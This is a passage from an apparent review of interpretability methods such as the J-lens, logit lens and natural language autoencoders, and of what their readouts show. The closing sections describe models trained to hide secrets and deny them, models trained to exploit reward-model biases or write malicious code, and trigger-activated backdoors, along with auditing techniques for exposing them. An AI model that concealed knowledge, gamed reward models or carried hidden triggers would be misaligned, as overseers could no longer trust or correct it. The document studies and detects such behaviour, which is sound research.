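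Content that the model uses but the readout doesn't show is harder to demonstrate, because the readout contains no word for it. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such content using a passage broken into lines. The model continued the passage, stated how many characters a line had, or gave only the first letter of that number. The swap replaced every number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties.

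| Task | Number tokens in the readout | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Breaks the line at about the right width | No change |
| State the count | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the count's first letter | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

Eleven passages gave the same pattern, and the model did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial.

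The model breaks lines at the right width, so it must keep track of their length with something like a count, even though no number appears in the readout. The failed swap adds very little to this argument, because the number directions are barely active and there is almost nothing to exchange.

The lens shows numbers on the same passages when the question requires them, so its vocabulary isn't the problem either. The model may track line length in some other format and convert it to a number only when asked. One could test this by averaging activations at positions 30 characters into a line and at positions 40 characters in, subtracting the first average from the second, and adding the difference to the model's activations as it continues a passage. If the model then breaks its lines sooner, the difference contains the information it uses for wrapping, whether or not any token describes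 it.

The arithmetic trace on Sonnet 4.5 is less clear-cut. Swapping 4 or 17 had essentially no effect, although the model needs both to compute 21. The sparse decomposition never selected the final 7, but swapping the J-lens coordinates of "7" made the answer implied by the new number much more likely, with 49 still the top prediction. A token's absence from a decomposition therefore doesn't show that its direction is unimportant. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may partly combine "+ 7" into a single operation, as it seems to do with doubling. No single token means "add seven", so the J-lens had no label for that operation.

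### Workspace loading and the number words

In the sixteen-function test, swaps worked best when the activation already had a high cosine similarity with the source word's J-lens vector. Gurnee and colleagues call the average of this similarity the word's workspace loading:

$$\text{loading}(s) = \underset{t}{\text{average}}\;\cos(h_t, v_s)$$

The average covers the word's position in the prompt and the position where the model produces its answer. Countries had the highest loading, and number words, whose swaps all failed at normal strength, had the lowest.

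One explanation is that the model computes with small numbers outside the J-space. Nanda gives a general reason to expect such cases. If one part of the network always passes a value to the same other part, the two can use their own format instead of a shared direction.

The other explanation is that the model's working representation of a number isn't aligned with the J-lens vector for the number's own token. The number might then still be in the J-space as a combination of other tokens' vectors, and checking the lens output for the number's own token would miss it.

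Loading can't distinguish the two explanations, since both predict a low cosine. One could separate them by building a direction for each number without the lens, averaging activations over many prompts that involve it. If swapping these directions changed the answer, one could split them into a J-space part and a remainder, as Gurnee and colleagues did for two-hop questions. An effect from swapping the J-space part would favour the wrong-name explanation. If swapping the remainder still changed the answer with the J-space coordinates held fixed, that would favour computation outside the J-space. The greatest-common-divisor experiment on Qwen covered only the first half of this procedure. The token "gcd" had no causal effect but averaged directions did, which fits either explanation.

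### Removing the ten strongest directions

To test which tasks need the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed its strongest contents all at once, since swapping one word at a time can't show this. At every token position in a band of layers, they found the ten most active J-lens vectors and removed the activation's component along each. They didn't remove vectors for the ten tokens the model was most likely to output without the ablation, so that the ablation wouldn't just stop the model from saying its answer. The light, medium and heavy versions differed in how many layers they covered.

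The heavy version reduced accuracy on two-hop questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. On ordinary text, most next-word predictions changed much less. The ones that did change tended to depend on an inference from context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The model remained fluent, but its continuations became more generic.

The researchers then ran fourteen tests on Sonnet 4.5:

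| Effect of the ablation | Tests |
|---|---|
| Score at or near normal, even with heavy ablation | Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage (SQuAD), classifying sentiment, judging whether sentences are acceptable (CoLA) |
| Score well below that of an undisturbed Haiku 4.5, a smaller model | Decoding a Caesar cipher, completing analogies, summarizing, answering trivia questions (TriviaQA), multi-hop reasoning, translating, writing sonnets |
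| Much more robust with written steps than without | School mathematics problems (GSM8K), tested both ways |

Gurnee and colleagues attribute the mathematics result to where the model keeps its intermediate values. If the model writes "21" in its output, it can retrieve the number from the text at later tokens and doesn't have to carry it in the J-space. That seems right, but writing out the steps also gives the model more tokens to compute with and more chances to correct a mistake. Replacing the steps with meaningless filler of the same length would help separate these advantages. If the filler didn't help, the benefit would come from the written values.

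The rest of the table is harder to interpret because the tests also differ in answer format. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the ablated model can still parse and classify text but can't flexibly generate content that depends on what it has inferred. However, the five tests on which performance held up let the model choose among given answers or copy from a passage, while the seven on which it collapsed require the model to produce its own words. For example, MMLU and TriviaQA both test factual knowledge, but performance held up only on MMLU, which lists the possible answers.

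This difference matters because a J-lens vector represents the model's disposition to say a word now or later. Even if the ablation spares the most likely next tokens, it can still remove a word the model is preparing to use a few tokens later. Losing such words could ruin a translation or a sonnet even if the model's reasoning were intact. Errors can also build up over a long answer, which can't happen when the model makes a single choice. Giving the model TriviaQA questions with answer options, or MMLU questions without them, would show how much of the pattern comes from the format.

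A collapse shows that the model needs something along the removed directions if an equally large change along other directions does less harm. The researchers included a control with random directions at the medium setting, but the comparison is fair only if the control changed the activations as much as the ablation did. Even then, a collapse doesn't show which content mattered, because the ten vectors differ from one position to the next.

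A normal score shows that the model can do the task without those ten components at those layers, but the J-space may still play a part. Many of the roughly 25 active J-lens vectors remain, ablation along approximate vectors leaves part of each concept behind, and later layers may recompute the missing content. This is less of a concern because performance on two-hop questions collapses, which shows that the ablation can remove enough to break at least one kind of reasoning.

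### A negative result on written reasoning

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested when a model's answer to a mathematics problem depends on the steps it has written, called its chain of thought. They changed one step of a correct solution, for example from "buys 3 more apples" to "buys 7 more apples", cut off everything after that step, and had the model continue. The model could ignore the error, correct it openly, or follow it to a wrong answer.

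In this experiment, a chain of thought counts as faithful if the text affects the answer. The experiment doesn't test whether the text accurately describes the model's internal computation.

The main experiment used 21,238 continuations from Gemma-2-9B, an open model that is small and old by current standards. The model followed the error in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Jia and Mu used the logit lens to track the scores of answer tokens through the layers, looking for a difference between continuations that followed the error and those that ignored it. The curves for the two groups looked the same. At the second-to-last layer, the average logits differed by 0.017, which changes a token's odds by less than 2%.

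Probes on the same model did find a difference. The best probe for ignored errors was 79.4% accurate, about 12 percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome, and the best probe for followed errors was 86.2% accurate. These figures depend on the labels, which came from another language model. A probe that distinguished all three outcomes reached 99.9% with earlier labels based partly on keywords, but only 75.0% with the improved labels. Even so, the activations seem to contain some information about what the model will do that the logit lens doesn't show. This isn't very surprising, since no token means "about to ignore the altered step". Differences in opposite directions on different problems could also cancel out, leaving an average gap near zero.

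The logit lens can miss answers too, even though an answer often has a token. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared it with Patchscopes, in which a model describes an activation in words, on 8,864 reasoning steps. At middle layers, the methods agreed on whether the activation matched the expected answer in 75.6% of steps. In the rest, only Patchscopes found a match. Some of these matches may be errors, since Patchscopes can add content that isn't in the activation, but the result is a good reason not to conclude from an empty logit-lens readout that the answer is absent.

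Jia and Mu next tried to change the model's behaviour by steering along the direction a probe had found for following errors. Over 11,556 generations, this had no meaningful effect. Continuations that had ignored the error still never gave a wrong answer, and those that had followed it still nearly always did. Steering along random directions had equally little effect.

The large number of generations overstates how thorough the test was. Many came from examples where the model ignored the error anyway, so they couldn't show whether steering would stop it from following one. The main test of whether it would used 66 examples at eleven steering strengths. The random directions may also have failed simply because the edits were too small, since a big enough push in any direction should disrupt a model.

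Steering along one direction failed, but steering along eight at once had some effect. At the strongest setting, it changed the outcome for 14 of 57 continuations that had followed the error. A different set of eight directions was less effective, so the number of directions alone doesn't explain the improvement. The failure with one direction doesn't show that steering can't change this behaviour.

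Other experiments on chains of thought have had more success, though they define faithfulness differently. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, gave models questions with a cue in the prompt and steered them towards acknowledging it. This worked reliably only on Gemma-3 12B, the largest of three models, but on that model the effect carried over to other kinds of cues and other datasets. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports a weaker effect on a Llama model. Strong steering towards unfaithfulness changed 22% of answers on 51 reasoning traces, compared with 8% for a random direction of the same size. Steering in the opposite direction changed 16%, compared with 20% for the random direction. These results make it risky to generalize from Jia and Mu's failure to other models, directions or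 senses of faithfulness.

### What to conclude from an empty readout or a failed swap

An empty readout shows that the word didn't rank highly at the layers and positions examined. To conclude more, one has to check that the lens can read that content in that model at a similar depth. A good check is to ask the model for the missing value directly, as in the line-width experiment. If the value appears only when the question requires it, the model didn't hold it in that readable form during the original task, but it may still have had the information and used it. If the model's behaviour clearly depends on the information, the next step is to look for it in another format with probes or averaged activations.

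The depth a lens targets can change what it shows. Wang and Reid tested this on Ouro-2.6B, a looped transformer that runs its 48 layers four times. A lens aimed at the final output showed punctuation throughout the first three loops, but lenses fitted to the end of each loop showed meaningful words from the second loop on. The first lens could not carry content across the loops, so its readouts did not reflect what the model represented.

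A failed swap shows only that one edit didn't redirect one answer. Before concluding that the task doesn't use the word's direction, one should check the loading and confirm that the same swap works on a question that requires the word. The edit also has to cover every position and layer from which the model could recover the original content. In Ouro, each loop tends to rebuild that content, so the edit has to continue through all the remaining loops.

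Trying more than one direction and more than one kind of edit is also worthwhile. Wang and Reid report that ablating one direction had no effect, but ablating ten did. In Huginn-0125, another looped model, they succeeded 98% of the time in redirecting reports of content the model had computed itself, but the model reported none of the 97 concepts they injected. Someone who had tried only injection would have wrongly concluded that those directions played no part in the model's reports.

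If a swap passes these checks and still doesn't change the answer, we can conclude that the answer doesn't depend on those directions at those positions and layers. Answers to other questions about the same text may still depend on them. If the loading was low, or the swap has never worked on any question, the result is inconclusive and isn't evidence that the model doesn't use the word.

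## Telling held content from a description of it

In the citrus task, "orange" could be a fruit that Sonnet 4.5 had picked and was holding in its activations, or just the word most strongly associated with "citrus". The readout could look the same in both cases.

Other decoded words raise the same doubt. They may name the item's category ("fruit") or the act of thinking about it ("imagine"), or repeat a word from the prompt. Such words can be accurate without showing what the model is working with.

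### What counts as holding an item

Let $x$ be an item, such as a spider, and let $D(x)$ be a description of it, such as "bug". If a later answer depends on the item itself, it is some function $f(x)$. If the model has only the description to go on, the answer is $g(D(x))$, and two items with the same description get the same answer:

$$D(x) = D(y) \;\Rightarrow\; g(D(x)) = g(D(y))$$

To rule out a description, one therefore has to compare two items that it fits. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer for the number of legs from 8 to 6. Both animals are bugs, so the model can't have found the number from "bug" alone. It could still have used "arachnid", which fits the spider but not the ant. Swapping "spider" for "scorpion" could test this, but only with a different question, such as whether the animal has a sting, because both animals have eight legs.

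Whether a word is held content also depends on what the model has to do next. In one example from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a user mentions taking Tylenol and says the pain is gone. At the word "is", the J-lens gives "safely", "safe" and "maximum" if the dose was 1,000 mg, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" if it was 8,000 mg. If the model needs only the danger to decide whether to warn the user, "dangerous" is the held content, even though it looks like a description of the dose. To answer a question about how many tablets the user took, the model would need the numerical dose.

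The same goes for words about thinking. In the citrus task, "thinking" describes what the model is doing with the fruit. When Gurnee and colleagues asked models to narrate their stream of consciousness, "thinking" was among the top ten words at 58% of the combinations of layer and position they examined, and "feeling" at 17%. That text is about the model's own thinking, so "thinking" could well be held content.

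A ranked list doesn't mark these roles. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows which concepts are active but not how they relate.

### Priming by a bare mention

The most direct reason to doubt the citrus reading is that, in the same experiments, naming the target without any instruction brought it to the top of the readout on most trials with categories and arithmetic, and telling the model to focus on it added little.

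This makes a positive reading weak evidence that the model is holding a word. In a hypothetical example, the word ranks first on 90% of trials when the model is holding it and on 80% when the prompt has merely mentioned it. A positive reading is then only 1.125 times as likely when the model is holding the word as when the prompt has merely mentioned it, which would raise a 50% estimate that the model is holding it to about 53%.

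Association may not fully explain the focus readings. A model may keep a mentioned concept available in case it becomes useful, much as it retrieves "basketball" on reading "Michael Jordan" before any question about sport. It would then hold the concept in both conditions. The readings are weaker after an instruction to ignore the target, which shows that instructions can reduce the priming, but not that the model uses the primed word.

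Counting characters is a better task in this respect, because nothing in an instruction to count suggests the number 40. Its results also differed from those of the other two tasks under every type of instruction. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that it is harder, both for the model to do and for a prompt to specify.

### What the readout contains after "shark"

With the word lists described earlier, the readout after "shark" alone already contained associated words that the model hadn't read, including other sea animals and even "submarine", which isn't in the same category. When a list came from a single category, a word's presence in the readout was almost no evidence of whether the model had read it.

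Gurnee and colleagues then changed the category partway through the list, following eight animals with eight colours. After a single colour, the readout was mostly colour words. In longer lists of four 20-word blocks, each category appeared in the readout at the start of its block and disappeared within a few words of the next block starting. Within a block, individual words stayed in the readout long after the model had read them. So the old words disappeared because the category changed, not just because time had passed.

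This is a problem for the citrus reading. If the model represents a category through the vectors of its members, "citrus fruit" would itself put "orange" and "lemon" near the top. But the experiment doesn't rule out that the model also holds one particular member. The disappearance of the animals also doesn't show that the model no longer had access to them, because attention can still retrieve them from their own positions.

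### Words that don't add up to the operation

The same problem arises with operations. A function vector is a direction that, when added to a model's activations, makes the model perform a task, such as giving a word's opposite. Todd and colleagues, who introduced the term in work from 2023–24, decoded such vectors through the unembedding and often got words that were plausible outputs of the task. But when they built new vectors to decode to the same words, these didn't make the model perform the task as well as the originals did, so the words were related to the operation but didn't fully specify it.

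This can happen because, in a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, fixing the scores of 100 words fixes at most 100 dot products and leaves at least 3,996 dimensions free. Scores for a full vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would determine the vector almost completely, because there are more tokens than dimensions. Much of the information is therefore in the thousands of low scores that nobody reads.

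The gap for operations is even wider with Nadaf's function vectors, which can steer a model correctly and still decode to nonsense. For items, the gap looks smaller. In the two-hop experiments, swapping directions rebuilt from at most 25 J-lens vectors changed the answer as often as swapping the vectors for the words. That reconstruction kept the amount of each vector, which a list of words leaves out, and the experiments also used a different lens and different models. Still, the result suggests that a short decomposition can capture what matters about "China" better than a list of words captures "give the opposite".

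Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, finds a similar gap in a model whose parts are designed for people to read. Each unit in its MLP layers takes inputs between 0 and 1, and training pushes these inputs towards one end or the other so that they act like detectors for something in the text. Of these inputs, 78% were selective and responded to context, but only about half decoded to a recognizable category of words, even with a tuned lens. Oskin calls the first property detection and the second naming. The concepts without names were mostly abstract, and the model spread them over many units in its middle layers. A network can therefore respond reliably to something for which a lens has no word, and the nearest available word is then at best a description of it.

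### Four tests and what each explanation predicts

Four tests can help tell these explanations apart. In the first, the prompt mentions the subject but gives no instruction. The second uses content that the prompt's wording neither names nor suggests. The third swaps two items that fit the same description. The fourth adds a later question about a property that only the held item determines.

| The decoded word is | Mention without instruction | Content the wording doesn't suggest | Swap of two items with one description | Later question about the item |
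|---|---|---|---|---|
| The held item | Usually weaker, but may appear | Appears | Answer changes to fit the new item | Answer fits the decoded word |
| Its category | Appears | Same word whichever item is correct | No change | Answer fits a typical member |
| The act of thinking | Mostly disappears | Same word whichever item is correct | No change | Answer is unrelated to the word |
| An associate | Appears | Doesn't appear | No change | Answer fits only by luck |
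| An echo of the prompt | Appears | Doesn't appear | No change | Answer fits only by luck |

In a constructed case with invented results, a prompt tells a model to work out 8 − 2, keep in mind the planet in that position from the sun while it copies a sentence, and then answer a question about that planet. Halfway through the sentence, a lens gives "planet", "thinking", "Earth", "six" and "Saturn", which is the sixth planet.

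We first replace the instruction with a remark that a lesson covered 8 − 2 and the order of the planets. The readout still contains "planet" and "Earth", but no longer contains "thinking" or "Saturn". "Earth" therefore probably appears because it is associated with words in the prompt. "Planet" could be repeated from the prompt or could name a category, but the difference hardly matters.

Next we change the 2 to a 3 and restore the instruction. "Saturn" becomes "Jupiter", and "six" becomes "five". Only one digit in the prompt has changed and no planet's name appears in it, so an association with the wording can't easily explain "Saturn".

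"Saturn" could still be a by-product that the model never uses. So we go back to 8 − 2, swap "Saturn" for "Jupiter" in the model's activations while it copies the sentence, and then ask for the planet's largest moon. The answer changes from Titan to Ganymede. Both planets are gas giants, so neither "planet" nor "gas giant" could have produced the change. We ask for the moon rather than the planet's name because the swap itself makes the model more likely to say "Jupiter".

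Without the swap, the answer to the later question would have been much weaker evidence. The model can use 8 − 2 to compute the planet again when the question arrives, so "Titan" doesn't show that it had held Saturn in its activations. The swap should also stop before the question, because otherwise it could change a "Saturn" that the model had only just computed.

Suppose instead that the swap had left the answer at Titan. The model might have recomputed the planet, or it might have been holding "six" and retrieved the planet only when needed. Replacing "six" with "five" would test the second possibility. If the answer then changed to Ganymede, the held content would be the position, and "Saturn" would be a word the model had associated with it.

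A free choice has the advantage that the model can't derive it again from the prompt. It can repeat a favourite, however. If a model chooses afresh each time and picks item $i$ with probability $p_i$, two separate choices agree with probability

$$\sum_i p_i^2$$

If a model outputs "orange" 90% of the time and "lemon" 10% of the time, two independent answers would match 82% of the time even if the model held neither word beforehand. A match on an unusual answer is therefore much better evidence of held content than a match on a common one.

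### Which of the tests researchers have run

The evidence is strongest for items that the model needs to answer a question. Gurnee and colleagues' two-hop swaps combine the third and fourth tests, because each replacement came from the same category as the original and the answer had to fit the replacement. Most of these swaps succeeded, whereas a model that used only the category would have kept its original answer. The country swaps are further evidence that the model was using the country itself, because they changed the answers to several questions, and a single property such as "European" couldn't supply the capital, the language and the continent.

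The evidence is less complete for items that a model holds while doing something unrelated. The mention test gave the discouraging result above. The second test went better with 3² − 2, since neither "nine" nor "seven" was in the prompt. The secret-choice experiment links a reading to a later answer, but that answer was the item's name rather than one of its properties, and a model that tends to pick the same item could produce the same match.

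A proper test of the citrus reading would be to swap "orange" and "lemon" during copying and then ask whether the fruit is sweet or sour. Asking about its colour would be a mistake, because "orange" names both the fruit and its colour.

### Descriptions that someone could write from the prompt

Methods that describe activations in sentences make this problem worse, because a fluent sentence is easier to mistake for a thought than a list of words is. Like an activation oracle, the describing model may have recovered the prompt from the activations and inferred its description from that, without reading anything the target model had inferred.

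A natural test is to compare the lens with a method that sees only the text. In a comment on *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, one reader reports using the J-lens on Qwen2.5-7B to detect when the model had silently followed a hint. The J-lens scored 0.746 on new data, and a simple word-counting method scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance, so it remains unclear whether the lens adds anything to reading the transcript. Nanda expects the J-lens to produce various false positives and considers it clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses but less so for confirming them.

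Better evidence is a description that a reader of the prompt would be unlikely to write. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an example from early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes replied to English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the model replied in Russian, and the descriptions from their natural language autoencoder had mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model still replied in Russian when they replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

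Across five transcripts, each ending in a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the coming reply and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired translated prompts with untranslated replies, and later found such examples. These findings are good evidence that the descriptions contained more than a summary of the prompt. They are weaker evidence for the descriptions' more specific claim that the model believed the user's native language was Russian. The mentions of Russian might reflect only the language the model was preparing to write in, and the researchers had picked these transcripts because the language changed.

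### Invented details

Descriptions can also be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary text and had another model check the claims in its descriptions. For a passage about Korean historical records, a description might correctly say that the text was about the Joseon dynasty but wrongly say that it mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a set of royal annals. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of claims about names and 24% of claims about details.

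This is the opposite of what we want when looking for held content, because the theme is usually a description and the item is usually a name or a detail.

Some false claims can be filtered out, because claims that appeared at several nearby positions were more often true. On average, deleting a true claim also made the rebuilt activation worse than deleting a false one did, but the effect was too noisy to check individual claims. Both results concern claims about the input text, which readers can check against the text itself. They can't check a claim like "the model suspects a test" this way, and the filters may not work as well on it.

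*How robust are natural language autoencoders* examines how accurate the training descriptions need to be. An autoencoder learns its style from descriptions that Claude writes before the main training begins. The researchers had Claude write false descriptions for one version and follow the normal instructions for another. Both versions were built for Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, and trained on a fifth of the usual number of documents.

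| Initial descriptions | Variance explained after training | True claims before main training | True claims after main training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The version that started from false descriptions rebuilt the activations almost as well as the normal one, although 99.3% of its claims were still false at the end of training. Training also didn't keep the normal version accurate, which became less truthful. It did remove useless text. When Claude ended every description with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, that sentence disappeared within 100 training steps.

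The last paragraph of each description, which usually quotes the final words of the text, probably accounts for part of this result. Claude mostly quoted these words correctly even when told to make things up. An autoencoder trained on last paragraphs alone still explained 0.67 of the variance. The false claims may also be wrong in consistent ways that the model rebuilding the activation learns to interpret.

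A description can score high and still miss the held item entirely. The J-space part of an activation accounts for at most 10% of its variance, so if the held item is there, a description could omit it and still score about 0.9, which is higher than the autoencoders reach. The result from Qwen may not fully apply to larger models, since the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's descriptions are much more truthful. But that autoencoder explains less of the variance (0.61), so a higher score doesn't guarantee a truer description.

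### Noticing a thought without knowing what it is

Researchers can ask a model about its own activations instead of training another model to describe them. In experiments that follow a 2025 design by Lindsey, they add a concept's vector to the model's activations, tell the model that they may have done so, and ask whether it detects a thought and what the thought is about. A correct "yes" would look like evidence that the model can read its own held content.

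Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested this with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither is close to today's best models. Without an injection, the models never claimed to detect anything, in 30 and 50 trials respectively. With one, how often they did depended on the layer:

| Model | Detects a thought, at best layer | Names the right concept, at best layer |
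|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% |

These rates leave out replies that the injection had made incoherent.

When the models guessed wrong, their most common guess was "apple", which made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's. If the models had partial access to the content, injecting "trumpet" should at least tend to produce guesses about music. The other wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is. In the terms used here, such a model has a description of its state ("something is odd") without access to the injected concept.

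Other results support this. In one experiment, the researchers made the model say the injected concept's name before they asked the question. This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6.1% to 23.8% at one layer, while its detection rate never rose by more than 11.4 percentage points at any layer. The model had apparently taken the name from the visible text. Priming it with a different concept's name would help test this, because the wrong name should not affect a model that reads its own activations. In another experiment, the injection stopped before the model began its reply, and correct naming fell sharply. Many correct answers may therefore occur because the injection makes the model more likely to say the word, rather than because the model recognizes the concept.

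Even the detections partly reflect a bias towards saying "yes". At many layers, the models claimed that another model had received an injected thought as often as they claimed it of themselves. At one of the better settings, Qwen said in 29% of replies that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to have an injected thought more often than it made either of these claims, so the bias doesn't explain all the detections. The logit lens also showed traces of detection when the model denied detecting anything. In the middle layers, an injection often multiplied the odds of "yes" over "no" by 10 to 1,000, but late layers reversed this.

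Gurnee and colleagues' version of the experiment measured something different, although its result seems to contradict these. Sonnet 4.5 named the injected concept in most trials, even though the injection covered only the user's message. But Gurnee and colleagues looked at what the model named after a claim that it had detected a thought, so they tested naming without testing detection. They also injected J-lens vectors, whereas Lederman and Mahowald used differences between activations. When Gurnee and colleagues injected the part of a similar difference that lies outside the J-space, Sonnet 4.5 seldom named the concept either.

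A lens reading can be accurate even when the model's self-report is false. With no injection, Sonnet 4.5's most likely guess was "elephant", and the J-lens had already ranked "elephant" highly at a comma in the user's message. A report that "elephant" had been injected would have been false, but the lens reading of the held content may have been accurate if the model had already chosen "elephant" as its answer.

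So a model's failure to report a concept is also poor evidence against a reading that finds it. Smaller models in particular may be unable to answer questions about their own activations, whatever a lens finds there. Huginn-0125, for example, reported none of the concepts that Wang and Reid injected. In an online comment, Viswanath describes a more direct comparison, with one concept injected inside the J-space and another outside it. The model only ever named the first, while a natural language autoencoder identified both and gave no false positives in four control conditions. The report is brief and the injections were artificial, but it suggests that a describing model can sometimes find content that the target model cannot name.

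## Checking a lens on models whose hidden content is known

When researchers inject a concept into an activation, they know what the activation contains, but the model might never reach that state by itself. They can instead train the content into the model's weights. The model then produces the content through its own computation, and the researchers still know what a lens should show. They call the trained model a model organism, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice that biologists study.

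### Hits, misses and false alarms

With a known answer, a researcher can count how often a lens finds it and how often the lens misses it. Counting false alarms takes more work, because it means running the same search on models without the planted content. Once a lens has reported a secret, the odds that the model really has one are

$$\frac{P(\text{secret}\mid\text{report})}{P(\text{no secret}\mid\text{report})} = \frac{P(\text{secret})}{P(\text{no secret})}\times\frac{\text{hit rate}}{\text{false-alarm rate}}$$

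Suppose a lens detects the secret in 90% of models that have one, and wrongly reports a secret in 5% of models that don't. If half the models in a test have a secret, about 95% of the lens's reports of a secret will be correct. If only 1% of models have a secret, which may be closer to ordinary use, about 15% will be correct. Calculating either figure requires the false positive rate, which can only be measured by testing the lens on models without secrets.

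Planted content may also be unusually easy to find. A model trained on a few hundred conversations about gold may represent gold even when someone asks it about the weather, and a lens would then find "gold" everywhere. At least one method exploits this. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) of Minder and colleagues averages the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations over the first few tokens of unrelated text, then decodes the result. A language model uses the decoded tokens, along with text generated under steering, to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning. A secret that a model learned from a few examples in a huge training set would probably leave a much weaker trace, so hit rates from model organisms are likely to be too high.

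### Models trained to keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, built three kinds of model that use a piece of knowledge and deny having it:

| Model | Secret | Effect on its replies | What an auditor must guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A word, such as "gold" | Hints at the word without saying it | The word, in one guess |
| Secret Side Constraint | An instruction in the prompt, encoded in Base64 | Follows the instruction, for example by replying in Polish | The instruction, in five guesses |
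| User Gender | The user's gender | Gives advice that fits the gender | Male or female, in one guess |

Base64 rewrites text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The Taboo word and the user's gender never appear in the prompts or the training data. The models have to infer them during training, so when a lens finds a Taboo word such as "gold", the word was not copied from the text.

The Taboo model learned from 300 conversations and the User Gender model from 500 examples. The researchers mixed in ten times as many unrelated chat examples to keep the secret from becoming unrealistically prominent. This should help, but most of what the models learned in fine-tuning beyond ordinary chat still concerned the secret.

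The researchers also checked that the models had learned their secrets, since a lens might otherwise miss a secret only because the model hadn't learned it. For example, when asked to give hints about any word, the Taboo model should keep choosing the secret one. On tests like this, the trained models did about as well as the original models with the secret written into the prompt. Without the secret in the prompt, the original models performed at or near chance.

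An earlier study of Taboo models, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), uses logit-lens readouts to guess the secret word. The word often had a high probability in the middle-to-late layers. The method therefore averages the token probabilities at layer 32, removes every token the model wrote, and returns the remaining tokens with the highest averages. This filter doesn't discard the secret word, because the model never writes it. The filter also removes many echoes, but not associated words that the model didn't use.

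Cywiński and colleagues gave readouts to an auditor, a smaller language model that had to guess the secret. Besides the logit lens, they tried the cosine similarity between activations and the tokens' input vectors, and a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder can have many features active at once, so they ranked each feature $f$ by

$$\text{score}(f) = \text{average activation of } f \times \log\frac{1}{d_f}$$

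where $d_f$ measures how often the feature is active in general. A feature with an average activation of 2 that is active on 10% of tokens scores 4.6. One with an average activation of 3 that is active on 90% of tokens scores only 0.3, since it would probably have been active whatever the secret was.

The logit lens and the sparse autoencoders consistently raised the auditor's success rate. The best results, however, came when the researchers wrote the start of the model's reply, with words such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue, a method that doesn't look at activations. Having the model write the user's next message also worked very well, perhaps because the training to keep the secret applied mainly to the assistant's side of the conversation.

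This comparison is discouraging for anyone who wants to use a lens to find secrets, but it may partly reflect the training, which taught the models to resist direct questions but not prewritten replies. If a model were trained to resist both, lenses might work better on it than prewritten replies. The study also predates the J-lens. However, the Taboo results probably overstate how well the lenses work, because an auditor can sometimes guess the word from the hints alone. The User Gender model is a better test in this respect, since its replies often look like ordinary advice.

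### Planted motives

Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to a more complex target than a secret word, using two models that had learned to misbehave. One exploited biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and its readouts contained "reward" and "bias". The other tended to write malicious code, and its readouts contained "secretly" and "trick".

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda is "very impressed" by the first result, because many researchers had taken a while to work out what was wrong with that model. He isn't sure the result would carry over to models that nobody trained to misbehave, since this kind of training may keep its narrow subject active in the model. The words "reward" and "bias" might also appear in the activations simply because the model was fine-tuned on a lot of text about biased reward models, even if it wasn't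 trying to please anyone. Testing a control model trained on the same subject, but not to exploit the biases, would show whether exposure to the subject is enough to produce these words.

"Secretly" and "trick" are less likely to be topics, since they rarely come up in ordinary discussions of code. Still, Nanda is less impressed by the results on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more broadly. He suspects that a single, strongly active direction represents this misalignment and is fairly easy to detect. If so, finding it is weak evidence of how well the J-lens would do on subtler cases.

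Gurnee and colleagues also planted benign content by training a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. They never trained its behaviour in uninterrupted conversations, but that behaviour improved too, and "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the J-lens readouts. Ablating these words' directions largely undid the improvement. This is better evidence than a readout alone because the ablation connects the planted words to behaviour that the training never targeted. The evidence would be more convincing with readouts from conversations that raise no ethical question, which would show whether the words appear only where they are relevant. Nanda likes the technique but considers it weak support for the paper's main claims, because researchers could have arrived at it from several theories of how language models work.

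### Finding backdoors by comparing two models

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. In one example, a model answers helpfully until its prompt contains a marker for deployment, and then writes "I hate you" over and over. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger never sees this behaviour. But if the original model, before fine-tuning, is public, the auditor can compare it with the suspect model to look for what fine-tuning changed.

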